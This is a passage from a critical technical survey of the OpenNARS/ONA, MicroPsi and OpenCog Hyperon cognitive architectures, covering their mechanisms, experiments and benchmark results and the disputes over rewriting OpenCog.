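OpenNARS organises its memory by concept. The concept "bird" gives access to the beliefs, questions and goals that directly involve birds. Most NAL rules need two statements that share a term, so the program looks for pairs within one concept instead of comparing every belief with every other.

In each cycle, the program picks a concept, picks a task from it (a new belief to absorb, a question or a goal), and follows a link to a related belief. It applies whatever rules fit the task and the belief, and adds the results to its list of tasks. If a user asks whether a robin is an animal, the program may find this question under "robin" and combine it with the belief that a robin is a bird, which produces the new question of whether a bird is an animal. If a later cycle finds the belief that answers the new question, the program can deduce the answer to the original one.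 It may work on hundreds of other tasks in between, and it may never get back to this question.

OpenNARS chooses which items to process by a weighted lottery. Each item has a priority between 0 and 1, and an item with twice the priority has about twice the chance of selection. Wang and colleagues rejected a strict ranking because few tasks in NARS ever finish, so the items at the top would prevent the others from ever being selected. With a lottery, a low-priority item is occasionally selected and can gain priority if it proves useful.

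Priorities fade at a rate that depends on a second number, durability. An item with a priority of 0.8 and a durability of 0.5 drops to 0.4 after one period and 0.2 after two. A third number, quality, sets a floor below which the priority will not fade. Questions also lose priority once they have a good answer. If the answer to the robin question has a confidence of 0.81, the question keeps 19% of its priority, which leaves more time for unanswered questions.

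Each container of items has a fixed size. When it is full, the program deletes the item with the lowest priority, even if that item is true and would have been useful later. The conclusions the system can reach therefore depend on what it has been working on recently, and it may answer the same question differently on different days. A new input can also revive an old question that shares a concept with it. Wang and colleagues suggest this could explain inspiration.

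### OpenNARS for Applications

OpenNARS was used both to try out research ideas and for practical projects, and it became hard to maintain. Patrick Hammer and Tony Lofthouse wrote a new program in C, OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), which uses the same logic and language but a different control mechanism. They write in *‘OpenNARS for Applications’* that the new mechanism removed much of the old one's complexity.

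ONA works on events, which are statements with a time attached, such as "the ball is on the left now". It keeps them in a queue of limited length and always takes the ones with the highest priority, whereas OpenNARS chooses partly by chance. ONA combines each event with beliefs from a limited number of currently active concepts, then returns the event to the queue with a lower priority. New input starts at the highest priority, so ONA can react quickly when something changes.

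ONA also forgets differently, deleting the least useful concept when its concept memory is full. A concept's usefulness depends on the number of times it has been used, divided by one more than the number of steps since its last use. A concept used 20 times, most recently 99 steps ago, scores 20/100 = 0.2. A new concept just used for the first time scores 1, so ONA would delete the older one first.

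Another change was to separate reasoning about action and timing from reasoning about general facts. Here is a rule of the first kind that ONA learned in an experiment:

`<(<A1 --> [left]> &/ ^left) =/> G>`

ONA can learn a rule that if the symbol A1 is on the left and the system then performs the operation "left", the goal G will follow. It starts with no such rules, so it tries operations at random, which its developers call motor babbling. When an operation happens to lead to G, ONA forms a rule by induction. The longer the delay between the events, the less evidence it counts for the rule.

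A failed prediction should count against a rule, but it is hard to say how long to wait before deciding that a prediction has failed. ONA avoids the problem by adding a little negative evidence as soon as the rule's conditions are met. If the goal then follows, it adds enough positive evidence to outweigh the negative evidence.

When a goal comes up, ONA compares the rules that lead to it and performs the operation with the highest expectation, if that expectation passes a set threshold. If none does, ONA turns the conditions of those rules into subgoals and works backwards from them.

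Hammer and Lofthouse compared the two programs on a puzzle in which the system has to turn a screw without a screwdriver. They supplied facts about several objects, and the solution was to melt a toothbrush and reshape it. ONA consistently found it within 30 inference steps, while OpenNARS often needed 100,000 or more. In 24-hour runs of the video game Pong, OpenNARS hit the ball 2.5 times for every miss and ONA hit it 156.6 times. ONA's version of the Pong test was harder, with a faster ball and an extra operation to learn.

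### Street cameras and a robot

The best-known practical use of OpenNARS was monitoring street-camera video. A separate program detected and tracked objects, and OpenNARS reasoned about that program's output. With a little general background knowledge and no information about the particular street, OpenNARS labelled the regions of the scene and identified jaywalking pedestrians. Hammer and Lofthouse report that this worked across a large variety of cameras, but they don't say how many jaywalkers it missed or how often it raised a false alarm.

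They did publish an accuracy figure for a similar but smaller arrangement, in which a neural network recognised drawn shapes and ONA answered questions such as what was to the left of the unfilled circle. Over ten trials, ONA answered correctly 80% of the time.

ONA has also controlled a robot with a camera and touch sensors. In *From operant learning to arbitrarily applicable relational responding*, Johansson and Hammer (2026) write that it adapted without reprogramming when a bottle tipped over or someone moved the bottle. They give no success rate, so this is evidence that ONA can run on a robot in real time, but it doesn't show how reliable ONA is.

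### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

There are better figures for games and simulated control tasks, where several researchers compared ONA with reinforcement learning, which trains a program through rewards. They usually chose Q-learning, a method from 1989. In its basic form, Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation and adjusts the table after each reward.

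Hammer ran each program ten times on each of four tasks. The scores are success rates, except in the last row, which counts pieces of food collected.

| Task | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without the "stop" action | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Robot in a grid | 91 | 87 |

Only the first version of Pong shows a clear difference between ONA and Q-learning. The bat kept moving until the program stopped it, so what happened next depended on earlier actions as well as on the position of the ball. Q-learning assumes that the current situation contains everything relevant, and it never learned to use "stop", whereas ONA did in seven of its ten runs. Including the bat's direction in Q-learning's input would probably have removed much of this advantage.

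The results were more mixed when other researchers ran the comparison. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon (2023) ran ONA and Q-learning ten times each, for 100,000 steps, in standard test environments. Q-learning did better at walking along a cliff edge, driving a taxi and playing Flappy Bird. ONA did better at crossing a frozen lake, including a slippery version in which the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Their paper, *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*, presents the results as graphs, without a table of final scores.

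The test conditions were not ideal for either system. ONA received a signal only when it completed a task, while Q-learning received all the rewards and penalties, which may have helped it at the cliff edge. But Q-learning used the same settings for every task, including a very high learning rate of 0.7. On slippery ice, that rate makes each lucky or unlucky slide change its estimates too much. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon acknowledge that different settings might have helped Q-learning, and they see it as an advantage that ONA needs less tuning. In ONA, the amount of existing evidence determines how much a new result changes a belief, so there is no learning rate to set.

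Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format*, tested how well five programs handled a sudden change. Each program first learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. The researchers then swapped the left and right controls, and later swapped them back. All five programs did much worse after the first swap. According to the abstract, only ONA returned to its original performance after the second.

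The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. In their discussion section, Eberding and colleagues write that two versions of Q-learning relearned the task faster after each swap, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract. They also ran ONA only five times, and most of the others 30 times. They gave ONA an extra action (applying no force) and a simplified description of the cart and pole. They had reasons for these adjustments, but they make it hard to tell how much of the result came from the way ONA learns.

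### Conditioning experiments

In *Machine Psychology* (2024), the psychologist Robert Johansson tested ONA as if it were a laboratory animal. He gave it three operant conditioning tasks, in blocks of 12 trials. In operant conditioning, an animal learns from the consequences of its actions, as when a rat learns to press a lever for food. Johansson turned off ONA's reasoning about general facts, so it could use only its rules for timing and action.

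In the first task, one symbol appeared on the left and another on the right, and ONA had to choose the side with A1. It was right in at most half the trials of any block without feedback. Once it received feedback, it reached 100% correct in the second block and stayed there when the feedback stopped.

In the second task, Johansson reversed the correct answer halfway through. ONA was right 75% of the time by the last block of retraining and 91.7% of the time in the final test. He also shows how a single failure lowered a rule's frequency from 0.98 to 0.74 and raised its confidence from 0.41 to 0.48. The failure supplied evidence with a frequency of 0 and a confidence of 0.19, which revision combined with the rule's earlier values. After enough failures, ONA went back to trying actions at random and found the new answer.

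The third task was harder because the correct side depended on another symbol, the sample. After one success, ONA had formed the full rule, which included both the sample and the position, with a confidence of 0.15, and a simpler rule that ignored the sample, with a confidence of 0.21. It used the simpler rule because its confidence was higher, and made mistakes. These mistakes counted as evidence against the simpler rule, and ONA eventually switched to the full rule and was right every time in the final test.

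The tasks were tiny, with two possible actions, and ONA received each situation as a few ready-made Narsese statements. But the experiments show exactly how the logic produces learning, because anyone can read the rules and check the arithmetic.

Johansson and Hammer then gave ONA more abstract tasks. After learning to match green with green and blue with blue, it correctly matched red with red and yellow with yellow, although neither colour had appeared in training. In a later study, ONA learned that some pairs of symbols were "same" and others "opposite", then worked out the remaining relations with 100% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For example, it had to infer that two symbols that are both opposite to a third are the same as each other. It had already practised this kind of inference with other symbols.

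For these later studies, however, the researchers added new mechanisms to ONA, including one that turns a learned pattern into a named relation such as "same". Johansson and Hammer state that this was not part of the original NARS design. The studies therefore show what the logic can do with suitable additions, but give less support to Wang's hope that one small set of principles would be enough.

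### NARS and language models

People rarely write in Narsese, so several researchers have used language models to translate for NARS. NARS-GPT, by Peter Isaev and Patrick Hammer, joins a GPT-style model to NARS so that a user can talk to the system in ordinary English. NARS handles the reasoning and keeps a lasting memory of what the user has told it.

In April 2026, Gabriel and Wang published a benchmark for this kind of translation in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*. It contains 1,000 short reasoning problems in English: 400 that take one or two steps, 300 that take three to five, and 300 that take six to nine. The correct answer to each is true, false or uncertain. One problem, for example, gives some facts about Jasiah's love of drawings and creativity, then asks about the claim that Jasiah is not innovative. None of the facts bear on this claim, so the answer is "uncertain".

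Each problem also comes with a version in formal logic and a Narsese program. To check the programs, Gabriel and Wang ran each one in ONA for 20 cycles before asking the question. They counted a frequency of at least 0.5 as true, 0.05 or less as false, and anything in between, or no answer, as uncertain. They kept only the problems that ONA answered correctly.

ONA's score on the benchmark is therefore 100% by construction and doesn't measure how well ONA reasons. The paper doesn't report how many problems were discarded, which would have been informative. The thresholds also ignore confidence, so a statement with equal evidence for and against counts as true. Failing to answer counts as answering "uncertain", so ONA can get a problem right when the correct answer is "uncertain" by not finding anything in time.

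The benchmark can measure how well a language model translates English into a program that ONA can use. Gabriel and Wang propose this as its main purpose, but have not yet published any scores. They trained a small language model, Phi-2, on the problems, but it answers true, false or uncertain directly, without using NARS. They call its early results encouraging but give no accuracy figure.

### Control, scale and perception

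Critics can reasonably object that what NARS concludes depends heavily on its control mechanism, whose formulas are largely a matter of judgement. The logic determines what could follow from two beliefs, but the system draws that conclusion only if its priorities lead it to combine them. Wang and colleagues reply that no strategy can be best in every situation, because the system can't predict what it will face. They argue that several strategies may be reasonable, each with its own "personality". They accept that some designs are worse than others, and that testing may lead them to change the formulas.

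No strategy is perfect for an unknown future, but the choice of strategy can make a large difference on a particular problem. OpenNARS and ONA use the same logic, but on the toothbrush puzzle one often needed thousands of times as many steps as the other.

Scale is a more serious problem, because nobody has shown that NARS works well with large amounts of knowledge. Johansson and Hammer note that each of their tasks used only two to six stimuli. Wang's design guarantees that each step stays short however much the system learns. It also limits the growth of new concepts by creating a compound such as "red ball" only when there is evidence that it is useful. But the system can still take too many steps, because more beliefs make more possible pairs, and the chance of picking the right pair in time may shrink.

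The other gap is perception, because ONA cannot use raw numbers or images until someone converts them into statements. For Flappy Bird, Beikmohammadi and Magnússon rounded two distances and joined them into a label such as "138_-4". ONA treats this label and "139_-4" as two different names and has no information that the positions are almost the same. The 2020 design for OpenNARS includes sensory channels that would summarise images and other signals in several stages, but people would design those stages rather than the system learning them. Wang and colleagues also allow for channels that run ordinary machine-learning programs and pass the results to NARS, much as the street-camera project had already done with its tracker.

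## How MicroPsi models motivation, emotion and action

Each MicroPsi agent (a program that senses and acts in some world) has a fixed set of needs, such as food and certainty, and every goal serves at least one of them. These needs explain where an agent's first goals come from, whereas a goal in NARS comes either from a user or from another goal the system already has. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), which compares several cognitive architectures, concludes that MicroPsi models motivation in the most detail.

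### Dörner's Psi theory

Dörner developed the Psi theory at the University of Bamberg, out of his research on how people solve complex problems. The theory treats a mind as a control system, like a thermostat that has to keep several quantities close to their targets at once in a changing world. The mind perceives, remembers and plans in order to do this. Dörner set out the theory in two German books, in 1999 and 2002. *PSI* (Dörner and Güss, 2013) summarises it in English, starting from five basic human needs.

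Dörner's group also wrote programs that simulated parts of the theory, and compared the programs' emotions with those of people working on the same kind of complex task. Bach, Bauer and Vuine (2007), in *MicroPsi*, call this comparison successful and say few cognitive architectures had anything like it. But they found the programs unsuitable for other researchers' experiments, because Dörner had left many details open and had not separated the general theory from his own code.

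Bach set out to supply those details. He defined the data structures, wrote formulas for the needs, and built a toolkit that other people could use to build and test agents. He also extended the list of needs, which in later versions of the model includes rest, status, justice and the wish to relieve another agent's suffering.

### From a need to an action

A MicroPsi agent's needs fall into three groups. The basic physiological needs are food, water and intactness (freedom from injury). The main social need is affiliation, which other agents satisfy by showing acceptance. The cognitive needs include certainty and competence. Certainty rises when the agent identifies an object or an expectation comes true, and falls when it meets something unknown. Competence rises with success and falls with failure.

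MicroPsi has no separate need to survive, since an agent that meets its other needs will usually stay alive. All the needs act at once, each with its own weight, whereas in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, people attend to hunger and safety before friendship.

Each need works like a tank that slowly drains. When the level falls below its target, an urge arises in proportion to the gap. If the target for water is 1 and the level is 0.4, the urge has a strength of 0.6, which the need's weight then scales up or down.

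An urge, such as hunger, does not by itself determine what the agent does. It becomes a motive when the agent connects it to a situation that could satisfy it, such as eating from a known berry bush.

Several motives can be active at once, but only one controls the agent's behaviour. The choice depends on how strong each urge is and how likely the agent is to satisfy it. To replace the current motive, another must also exceed it by a margin called the selection threshold. Without this margin, an agent halfway between food and water might keep turning back and never reach either. An agent with the threshold can still stop to drink if it passes a stream on its way to food.

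To act on the motive, the agent first looks for a habit that fits the situation. If it has none, it tries to build a plan from steps it remembers. If planning fails, it explores or switches to another motive.

The agent then learns from the result. It receives a pleasure signal when a need moves towards its target and a distress signal when the need moves away. The size of the signal depends on the change over a short interval, so eating produces pleasure but being full does not. Pleasure strengthens the link between the urge and the situation that relieved it. The agent also works backwards through its record of recent events and strengthens its links to the steps that led to that situation, so steps it first found by chance can become a plan.

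### Emotion as a setting of the whole system

MicroPsi has no emotion module. Instead, a few settings called modulators change how the whole agent perceives, remembers and plans:

| Modulator | Effect of a high setting |
|---|---|
| Arousal | The agent acts faster and with more energy |
| Resolution level | It considers more detail but takes longer |
| Selection threshold | It is less likely to switch to another motive |
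| Securing rate | It checks its surroundings more often |

Each emotion is a particular combination of these settings, pleasure or distress, and the state of the cognitive needs. In Bach (2016), *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture*, slides for an MIT course, anger arises when something, usually another agent, blocks an important goal. Arousal and the selection threshold rise, the resolution level falls, and the agent turns to punishing whoever is in the way. Sadness arises when every known route to the goal has failed and there is nobody to blame. Arousal falls, and a growing need for affiliation leads the agent to look for support.

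Modulators save computation. An agent in immediate danger has no time for a detailed plan, so a lower resolution level lets it make a rough one sooner. *A Framework for Emergent Emotions, Based on Motivation and Cognitive Modulators* (Bach, 2012) contrasts this approach with traditional models, which can describe an agent's emotional behaviour well but explain little about how emotion arises within its thinking.

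One could object that "anger" is just a label a programmer gives to a handful of numbers. Bach and colleagues partly accept this, writing that an agent must undergo such a change to experience an emotion but must also be able to reflect on its own state. The label is more informative if the agent then behaves as angry people do. Dörner's comparison with people matters for this reason, though he used his own programs rather than MicroPsi.

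Bach also used the model to describe personality. *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* gives each need four numbers: its weight, how much it gains from a success, how much it loses from a failure, and how fast it drains. An agent whose certainty and competence drain quickly and drop sharply after each failure will often be anxious, which corresponds to neuroticism. If they drain quickly but successes bring large gains, the agent will seek out new situations, which corresponds to openness. Bach calls choosing such settings straightforward, but this is also a weakness, because if the settings can be adjusted to reproduce any personality, there is not yet a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

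### When certainty and competence both fall

Suppose a thirsty agent walks to a spring it has used before. The spring is dry, and a strange object lies next to it. The failed expectation and the unknown object lower the agent's certainty from 0.8 to 0.2. The agent digs for water and finds none, which lowers its competence from 0.7 to 0.5. Its thirst stays about the same, but its estimated chance of finding water drops from 0.9 to 0.3.

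The Psi theory is mostly qualitative, so these numbers are only an illustration. In the table, each motive's score is the strength of its urge times the estimated chance of satisfying it, which is the simplest way to combine the two:

| Motive | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| Explore, to restore certainty | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| Practise a familiar skill, to restore competence | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |

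The motive to explore is now stronger than the motive to drink by far more than a selection threshold of, say, 0.1, so the agent stops looking for water and examines the object. Its modulators also change, with the stronger urges increasing its arousal and low competence and certainty making it check its surroundings more often. Bach's slides define anxiety as this combination of uncertainty, low competence, arousal and frequent checking.

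If the agent identifies the object, its certainty rises and it receives a pleasure signal. But if its chance of success at exploring is only 0.2, perhaps because earlier attempts went badly, the score for exploring is 0.16 and the agent practises a familiar skill instead. This matches Bach's rule that high uncertainty leads to exploration unless the agent is bad at exploring.

A later version of the model has a formula for whether an agent approaches an object or backs away from it. If s is the agent's skill at its current goal and v is the level of its competence need, then:

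dominance = √(v·s) + s − 1

When v is 0.5 and s is 0.7, dominance is 0.29 and the agent tends to approach the object. If s is 0.2 instead, dominance is −0.48 and the agent tends to retreat.

Certainty and competence can also move in opposite directions. An agent that expects to fail, and then does fail, loses competence but gains certainty because its prediction was right.

### Node nets

MicroPsi stores an agent's knowledge in a node net, a network of small units that pass numbers called activation to one another. *MicroPsi 2* (Bach, 2012) defines it formally. Activation enters a unit through a slot, which adds up everything it receives. The unit then calculates an output for each of its gates. Each link carries activation from a gate of one unit to a slot of another, multiplying it by the link's weight.

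For example, suppose two sensors with activations of 0.8 and 0.6 each connect to a unit through a link with a weight of 0.5. The unit receives 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. If its threshold is 0.5, it passes on the 0.7. If only one sensor is active, the unit receives 0.4 or 0.3 and passes on nothing, so it responds only when both features are present. With weights of 1, either sensor would be enough.

A neural network could do the same calculation. What makes the node net a symbolic memory as well is that different gates have different meanings. The basic unit, which Dörner called a quad, has four directional gates:

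| Gate | Leads to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| por | The next step | From "walk to the spring" to "drink" |
| ret | The previous step | From "drink" to "walk to the spring" |
| sub | A part | From "tree" to "trunk" |
| sur | The whole | From "trunk" to "tree" |

A fifth gate, gen, carries general associations. Larger units called concept nodes have further gates for categories, such as "an oak is a tree", and for connecting a concept to a word. An agent can temporarily block some types of link. If only sub links are open, activation flows only from wholes to their parts.

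Bach and Herger (2015), in *Request confirmation networks for neuro-symbolic script execution*, argue that systems combining neural networks with symbols should use the same kind of representation for both. Many such systems instead put them in separate layers, with a network for perception and a logic program for planning. Bach and Herger treat a symbol as a special case of a neural pattern, with link weights close to fixed values such as 0 and 1, so a programmer could start with a clear rule and let learning make it less clear-cut and more detailed.

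Some MicroPsi nodes, called native modules, can contain any program the developer likes, including whole procedures for planning or neural learning. Node nets connect these programs to the agent's knowledge, but ordinary code can still handle the hardest tasks.

### Request confirmation networks

In the Psi theory, an agent perceives an object by guessing what it is from some of its features and then checking whether the other features are where they should be. To recognise a tree, it might look for a trunk and then look higher up for leaves, so its description of a tree is also a small script of actions.

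Earlier versions of MicroPsi needed a central program to run these scripts and to backtrack when a guess was wrong. Request confirmation networks (ReCoNs) do without one. Each unit follows the same simple rules and exchanges messages only with the units next to it. At any moment it is in one of eight states:

| State | Meaning | Message to the unit above |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | It has no request | None |
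| Requested | A request has arrived | "Wait" |
| Suppressed | It has a request, but an earlier step comes first | None |
| Active | It starts sending requests to its parts | "Wait" |
| Waiting | Its parts are still working | "Wait" |
| True | One of its parts has confirmed | None |
| Confirmed | It is true and no later step remains | "Confirm" |
| Failed | None of its parts has confirmed or is still working | None |

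In the tree script, a unit for "tree" has two parts, "trunk below" and "leaves above", and a por link leads from the first part to the second. Each part has a sensor. The script then runs as follows:

1. "Tree" receives a request and passes it down its sub links to both parts.
2. "Trunk below" sends an "inhibit request" message to "leaves above", which becomes suppressed. "Leaves above" sends an "inhibit confirm" message back, so that the trunk alone cannot confirm the tree.
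3. "Trunk below" tells "tree" to wait and sends a request to its sensor. The sensor detects a trunk and confirms, and "trunk below" becomes true.
4. "Trunk below" stops inhibiting "leaves above", which becomes active and sends a request to its own sensor.
5. That sensor confirms too. No later step inhibits "leaves above", so it becomes confirmed and sends "confirm" to "tree", which becomes confirmed as well.

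If there are no leaves, "leaves above" fails and stops sending "tree" the wait signal. Since no part is then confirming or still working, "tree" fails too. If the trunk is missing, "trunk below" fails but keeps inhibiting "leaves above", so the agent does not look for leaves. Parts with no por link between them are alternatives. The network checks them all at once, and any one can confirm the whole.

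Removing the request from "tree" at any point stops the script and resets every unit. Bach and Herger show that ten simple artificial neurons can implement one unit, but MicroPsi 2 puts the whole unit into a single node to save memory and time. Its confirmations can be numbers between 0 and 1, so a match can be partial.

### From Java to Python

Bach and his colleagues developed the first MicroPsi from 2003 to 2009. It had about 60,000 lines of Java code and ran inside Eclipse, a programming environment. Maintaining it across operating systems and successive versions of Eclipse took more and more effort, especially once other teams began using it. The group started again in Python in 2011, and Bach presented the result the following year.

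Users work with MicroPsi 2 in a web browser, and the agents can run on another computer, so users need to install the system only if they want to customise it. The new version was easier to maintain than the old Java version, but at first it did less. In 2012, Bach called it "still fragmentary". It had only one simple simulated world instead of several, and it had lost the 3D display and the facial expressions. A connection to the video game Minecraft, added in 2014, gave the agents a much richer world to explore.

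### What the agents did

Agents in the Java version lived in simulated worlds, where they looked for resources, mapped their surroundings and learned from satisfying their needs. They could recognise simple objects and make simple plans, and their modulators changed with the situation. Bach and colleagues list these abilities but don't report how long agents survived, how often their plans succeeded, or whether agents with modulators did better than agents without them. That comparison would have been the most useful, because the case for modelling emotion this way depends on it.

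The group did publish figures for one component, which classified shapes. It turned each stored shape into a small neural network and used activation to pick the five most promising candidates, which it then compared with the new shape in detail. After training on five examples from each of eight categories, it was tested on 400 new shapes. It classified 44 out of 50 correctly in one category, and the paper gives the other results in a chart. Only a search through every stored example was more accurate, and that was far too slow to be practical. The component had also merged its 40 training examples into 30 broader ones. This is a respectable result for a way of organising memory, but the test didn't involve needs or emotions.

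There are no figures for MicroPsi's use in robots. Bach (2005), in *Studying Emotion and Interaction between Autonomous Cognitive Agents*, wrote that MicroPsi had served as a control system for robots, and the project's publication list includes a magazine article from the same year about a robot called MiniPsi. An undated project page about the Java version still listed the control of actual robots as a planned feature.

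Bach, then at Harvard, and Herger, of the Berlin company Micropsi Industries, tested ReCoNs in Minecraft with an agent that moved between fixed locations and learned to recognise each one. The agent saw the scene through a window of 16 by 16 sensors, which it moved from point to point. A small neural network learned to pick out visual features. When no existing script matched the scene, the agent built a new one from the features with activation above 0.8 and the eye movements needed to find them.

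The agent learned scripts for all the locations, stopped making new scripts and recognised every location. Bach and Herger don't say how many locations there were. The agent returned to the same fixed places, so the test shows that the mechanism works but not that it can handle a new angle or a missing object. Bach and Herger were still working on both problems. They acknowledged that quantitative tests of ReCoNs are limited because a ReCoN is a way of representing knowledge, not a new way of learning.

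The motivational model was tested even less. In 2012 Bach described it as limited to simple simulations with several agents, and planned to compare its problem-solving with that of people. According to his 2016 slides, social games for testing the model were a work in progress.

### OpenPsi and ReCoN-Ipsundrum

By 2012, OpenCog's developers had adapted MicroPsi's motivational model as OpenPsi, which later helped choose actions in their robot software. Wikipedia describes OpenPsi as a simple implementation of the Psi theory with an interface for modelling emotion in Hanson Robotics' robots. OpenCog already had the Atomspace for knowledge and PLN for reasoning, so it could use Dörner's account of needs without adopting MicroPsi's node nets.

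*ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (Sanyal, February 2026) did the reverse, using ReCoNs without the Psi theory. Sanyal, an independent engineer, wanted to see how easily a simple program could show behaviour that some researchers treat as a possible sign of consciousness. Sanyal started from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's theory that sentience depends on an "ipsundrum", a feedback loop that keeps a sensation going after its cause has gone.

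Sanyal's ReCoN was a simplified one. It had no neural learning, its script units had five states instead of eight, and the experiments used only the links between wholes and parts. Sanyal compared three versions: the ReCoN alone, the ReCoN with a feedback loop, and the ReCoN with both the loop and a simple model of affect, meaning pleasantness and arousal. The affect model came from the work of the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. Each version ran with 20 different random starting points. In the first three rows of the table, the agent had to cross a grid while avoiding hazards:

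| Average result | ReCoN | With loop | With loop and affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards touched | 14.30 | 2.45 | 0.26 |
| Reached the goal | 50% | 72% | 99% |
| Steps taken | 171.8 | 129.8 | 9.5 |
| Steps of caution after one painful contact | 5 | 5 | 90 |

When it had no task, the version with affect also stopped to look around 31.4 times in 200 steps, compared with 0.9 for the ReCoN alone. When Sanyal switched off the feedback loop partway through a run, the lingering sensory signal shrank by 20% in the version with only the loop and by 28% in the version with affect. The signal did not change in the ReCoN alone, which had no loop.

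In another test, the agents chose between a scenic route and a dull one. The versions without affect chose the scenic route 7 percentage points more often when it was the less familiar one, and the version with affect chose it 1 point more often. Sanyal interprets this as novelty seeking in the versions without affect and a stable preference in the version with it. But the 95% confidence interval for the 7-point difference runs from −2 to 16, so the versions without affect may not have been seeking novelty.

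Sanyal wrote pleasantness and arousal directly into the formula that the third version used to choose its actions, which also makes the large differences in the table less surprising. The other two versions counted pleasant input as zero, so only the third could register something as pleasant. Sanyal acknowledges this and doesn't claim that any of the agents is conscious. He mainly argues that such behaviour is easy to engineer, so researchers should also examine how a system works inside before treating its behaviour as evidence of consciousness.

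### Bach's later research

Bach moved to the MIT Media Lab in 2014 and later became a vice president of research at the AI Foundation. A later version of his motivational model was for conversational agents. Its modulators could influence an agent's posture and expression as well as its choices. Designers of cognitive architectures traditionally list the mind's functions and have programmers build each one. By then Bach had changed his view of this approach, because the success of deep learning suggested to him that a general learning system might acquire most of those functions itself, while the designer supplies the needs that determine what it pays attention to and learns.

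He has since worked mainly on consciousness, which he regards as something like software, a pattern in the brain's model of itself and the world. In 2025 he was executive director of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness. It is unclear whether the institute uses any MicroPsi code.

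## How OpenCog was rebuilt as Hyperon and joined to language models

The success of deep learning changed Bach's mind, but OpenCog's developers kept their plan of several designed parts sharing one memory. Around 2020 they began a new version, Hyperon, which has its own programming language, MeTTa. In 2026 Hyperon became the basis of OmegaClaw, an agent in which a language model can use Hyperon's memory and reasoning rules.

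### Why the developers started again

Goertzel and colleagues say the old system's main limits were that it scaled poorly and was hard to use. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov ran into a third problem when they connected OpenCog to Torch, a toolkit for neural networks. OpenCog was much slower than neural network software, especially on graphics processors, so programs that combined the two were inefficient.

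OpenCog also spread a program's logic over too many places. A developer might write rules for the rule engine, queries for the pattern matcher, Scheme scripts to call both, and code for individual Atoms to run. Goertzel (2020) called this division "suboptimal in various ways" in *Hyperon brainstorming documents*, a thread on the project's mailing list. The Hyperon team decided to turn the pattern matcher back into a simple search tool and put the program logic in a separate language around it.

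Goertzel also had a mathematical reason for rebuilding OpenCog. When the pandemic stopped most of his business travel in 2020, he returned to some theory he had set aside. He convinced himself that all the algorithms OpenCog needed could be approximated by folding and unfolding operations on a graph. Folding collapses a structure into a result, as in adding up a list of numbers. Unfolding grows a structure from a starting point, as in generating the possible next moves in a game. If a new language could run these operations quickly, logical reasoning, program evolution and attention should all become faster.

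### The dispute over the old code

In September 2020 Goertzel promised a complete rethink but had not decided on a complete rewrite. The following April, in *AGI Discussion Forum*, Goertzel (2021) gave Hyperon the aims of distributing the Atomspace over many computers and creating a new language. Linas Vepstas, the main developer of the existing Atomspace, replied that it was already distributed, since programs on different computers could exchange Atoms and query each other's data. He added that a new way of storing Atoms on disk was at least ten times faster than the previous one. He also warned that rewriting software from scratch is usually "a dire mistake", and that most of the other rewrites are very expensive and finish years late.

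Another list member, Adrian Borucki, thought Vepstas was describing remote access rather than a distributed system, which would divide one large Atomspace among, say, 100 machines, search all the pieces at once and combine the results. Vepstas answered that a simple program could do this by passing each query on to the other machines and collecting their replies. Goertzel mainly required that such searches be efficient, and he had no strong opinion on whether to build them on Vepstas's code. Only a trial on a very large Atomspace could have settled the question.

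While the Hyperon team wrote new code, Vepstas tried a compromise by running the new language, MeTTa, on the old Atomspace. When Ivan V. (2023), in *OpenCog Hyperon status*, asked the mailing list when Hyperon would be ready for testing, Vepstas replied that he had started this work and had one working example. Vepstas (2023), in *OpenCog.org website*, called it "a kind of insurance policy" and acknowledged that Hyperon's developers had no interest in it. The code, OpenCog's *MeTTa on the AtomSpace* (2023), was still at version 0.0.1 after its last update in May 2023, so nobody learned whether the old Atomspace could have supported MeTTa.

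Hyperon's first alpha release came five years after the first design documents, which makes Vepstas's warning about time look reasonable. It's unclear whether his alternative would have been quicker, because he never got beyond a small demonstration.

The two men also disagreed about what to call the old system. Goertzel had been calling it "OpenCog Classic", which he admitted was a bad joke about Coca-Cola Classic. Vepstas wanted to keep that name for the parts nobody maintained and give the Atomspace its own name, because it was still in use. In 2024 OpenCog's project page listed the Atomspace, its networking and disk storage, and the link parser as active and supported. The page offered full-time support to businesses but said the commercial projects "don't pay the bills". In May 2025 developers were still updating the main Atomspace repository, which OpenCog opened in 2015.

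### How MeTTa works

Goertzel had concluded in the 1990s that AGI researchers should avoid inventing programming languages. He thought too many of them had found after 30 years that they had spent their careers on the language. He made an exception for MeTTa because his team had already built prototypes in other languages and knew what it wanted to write.

MeTTa has four basic kinds of Atom. Symbols are names, such as `Plato`, and variables are placeholders, such as `$x`. Expressions are bracketed lists of other Atoms. Grounded Atoms connect MeTTa to things outside it, from numbers to neural networks. When a MeTTa program runs, its expressions go into an Atomspace, where they serve as both code and data.

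Goertzel and colleagues give a short program that begins with two statements:

```
(Fact (Human Plato))
(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))
```

The first records that Plato is human, and the second that any human is mortal. The program then asks what follows from them:

```
! (match &self (, (Implies $a $b) (Fact $a)) (Inferred $b))
```

The exclamation mark tells MeTTa to run this line immediately. `match` searches an Atomspace, and `&self` is the one that holds this program. The comma means that both of the patterns after it must fit, with the same values in the blanks. MeTTa then works as follows:

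1. It compares `(Implies $a $b)` with the stored rule. They fit if `$a` is `(Human $x)` and `$b` is `(Mortal $x)`.
2. The second pattern, `(Fact $a)`, has now become `(Fact (Human $x))`. This fits the stored fact if `$x` is `Plato`.
3. Since `$x` is `Plato`, `$b` is `(Mortal Plato)`.
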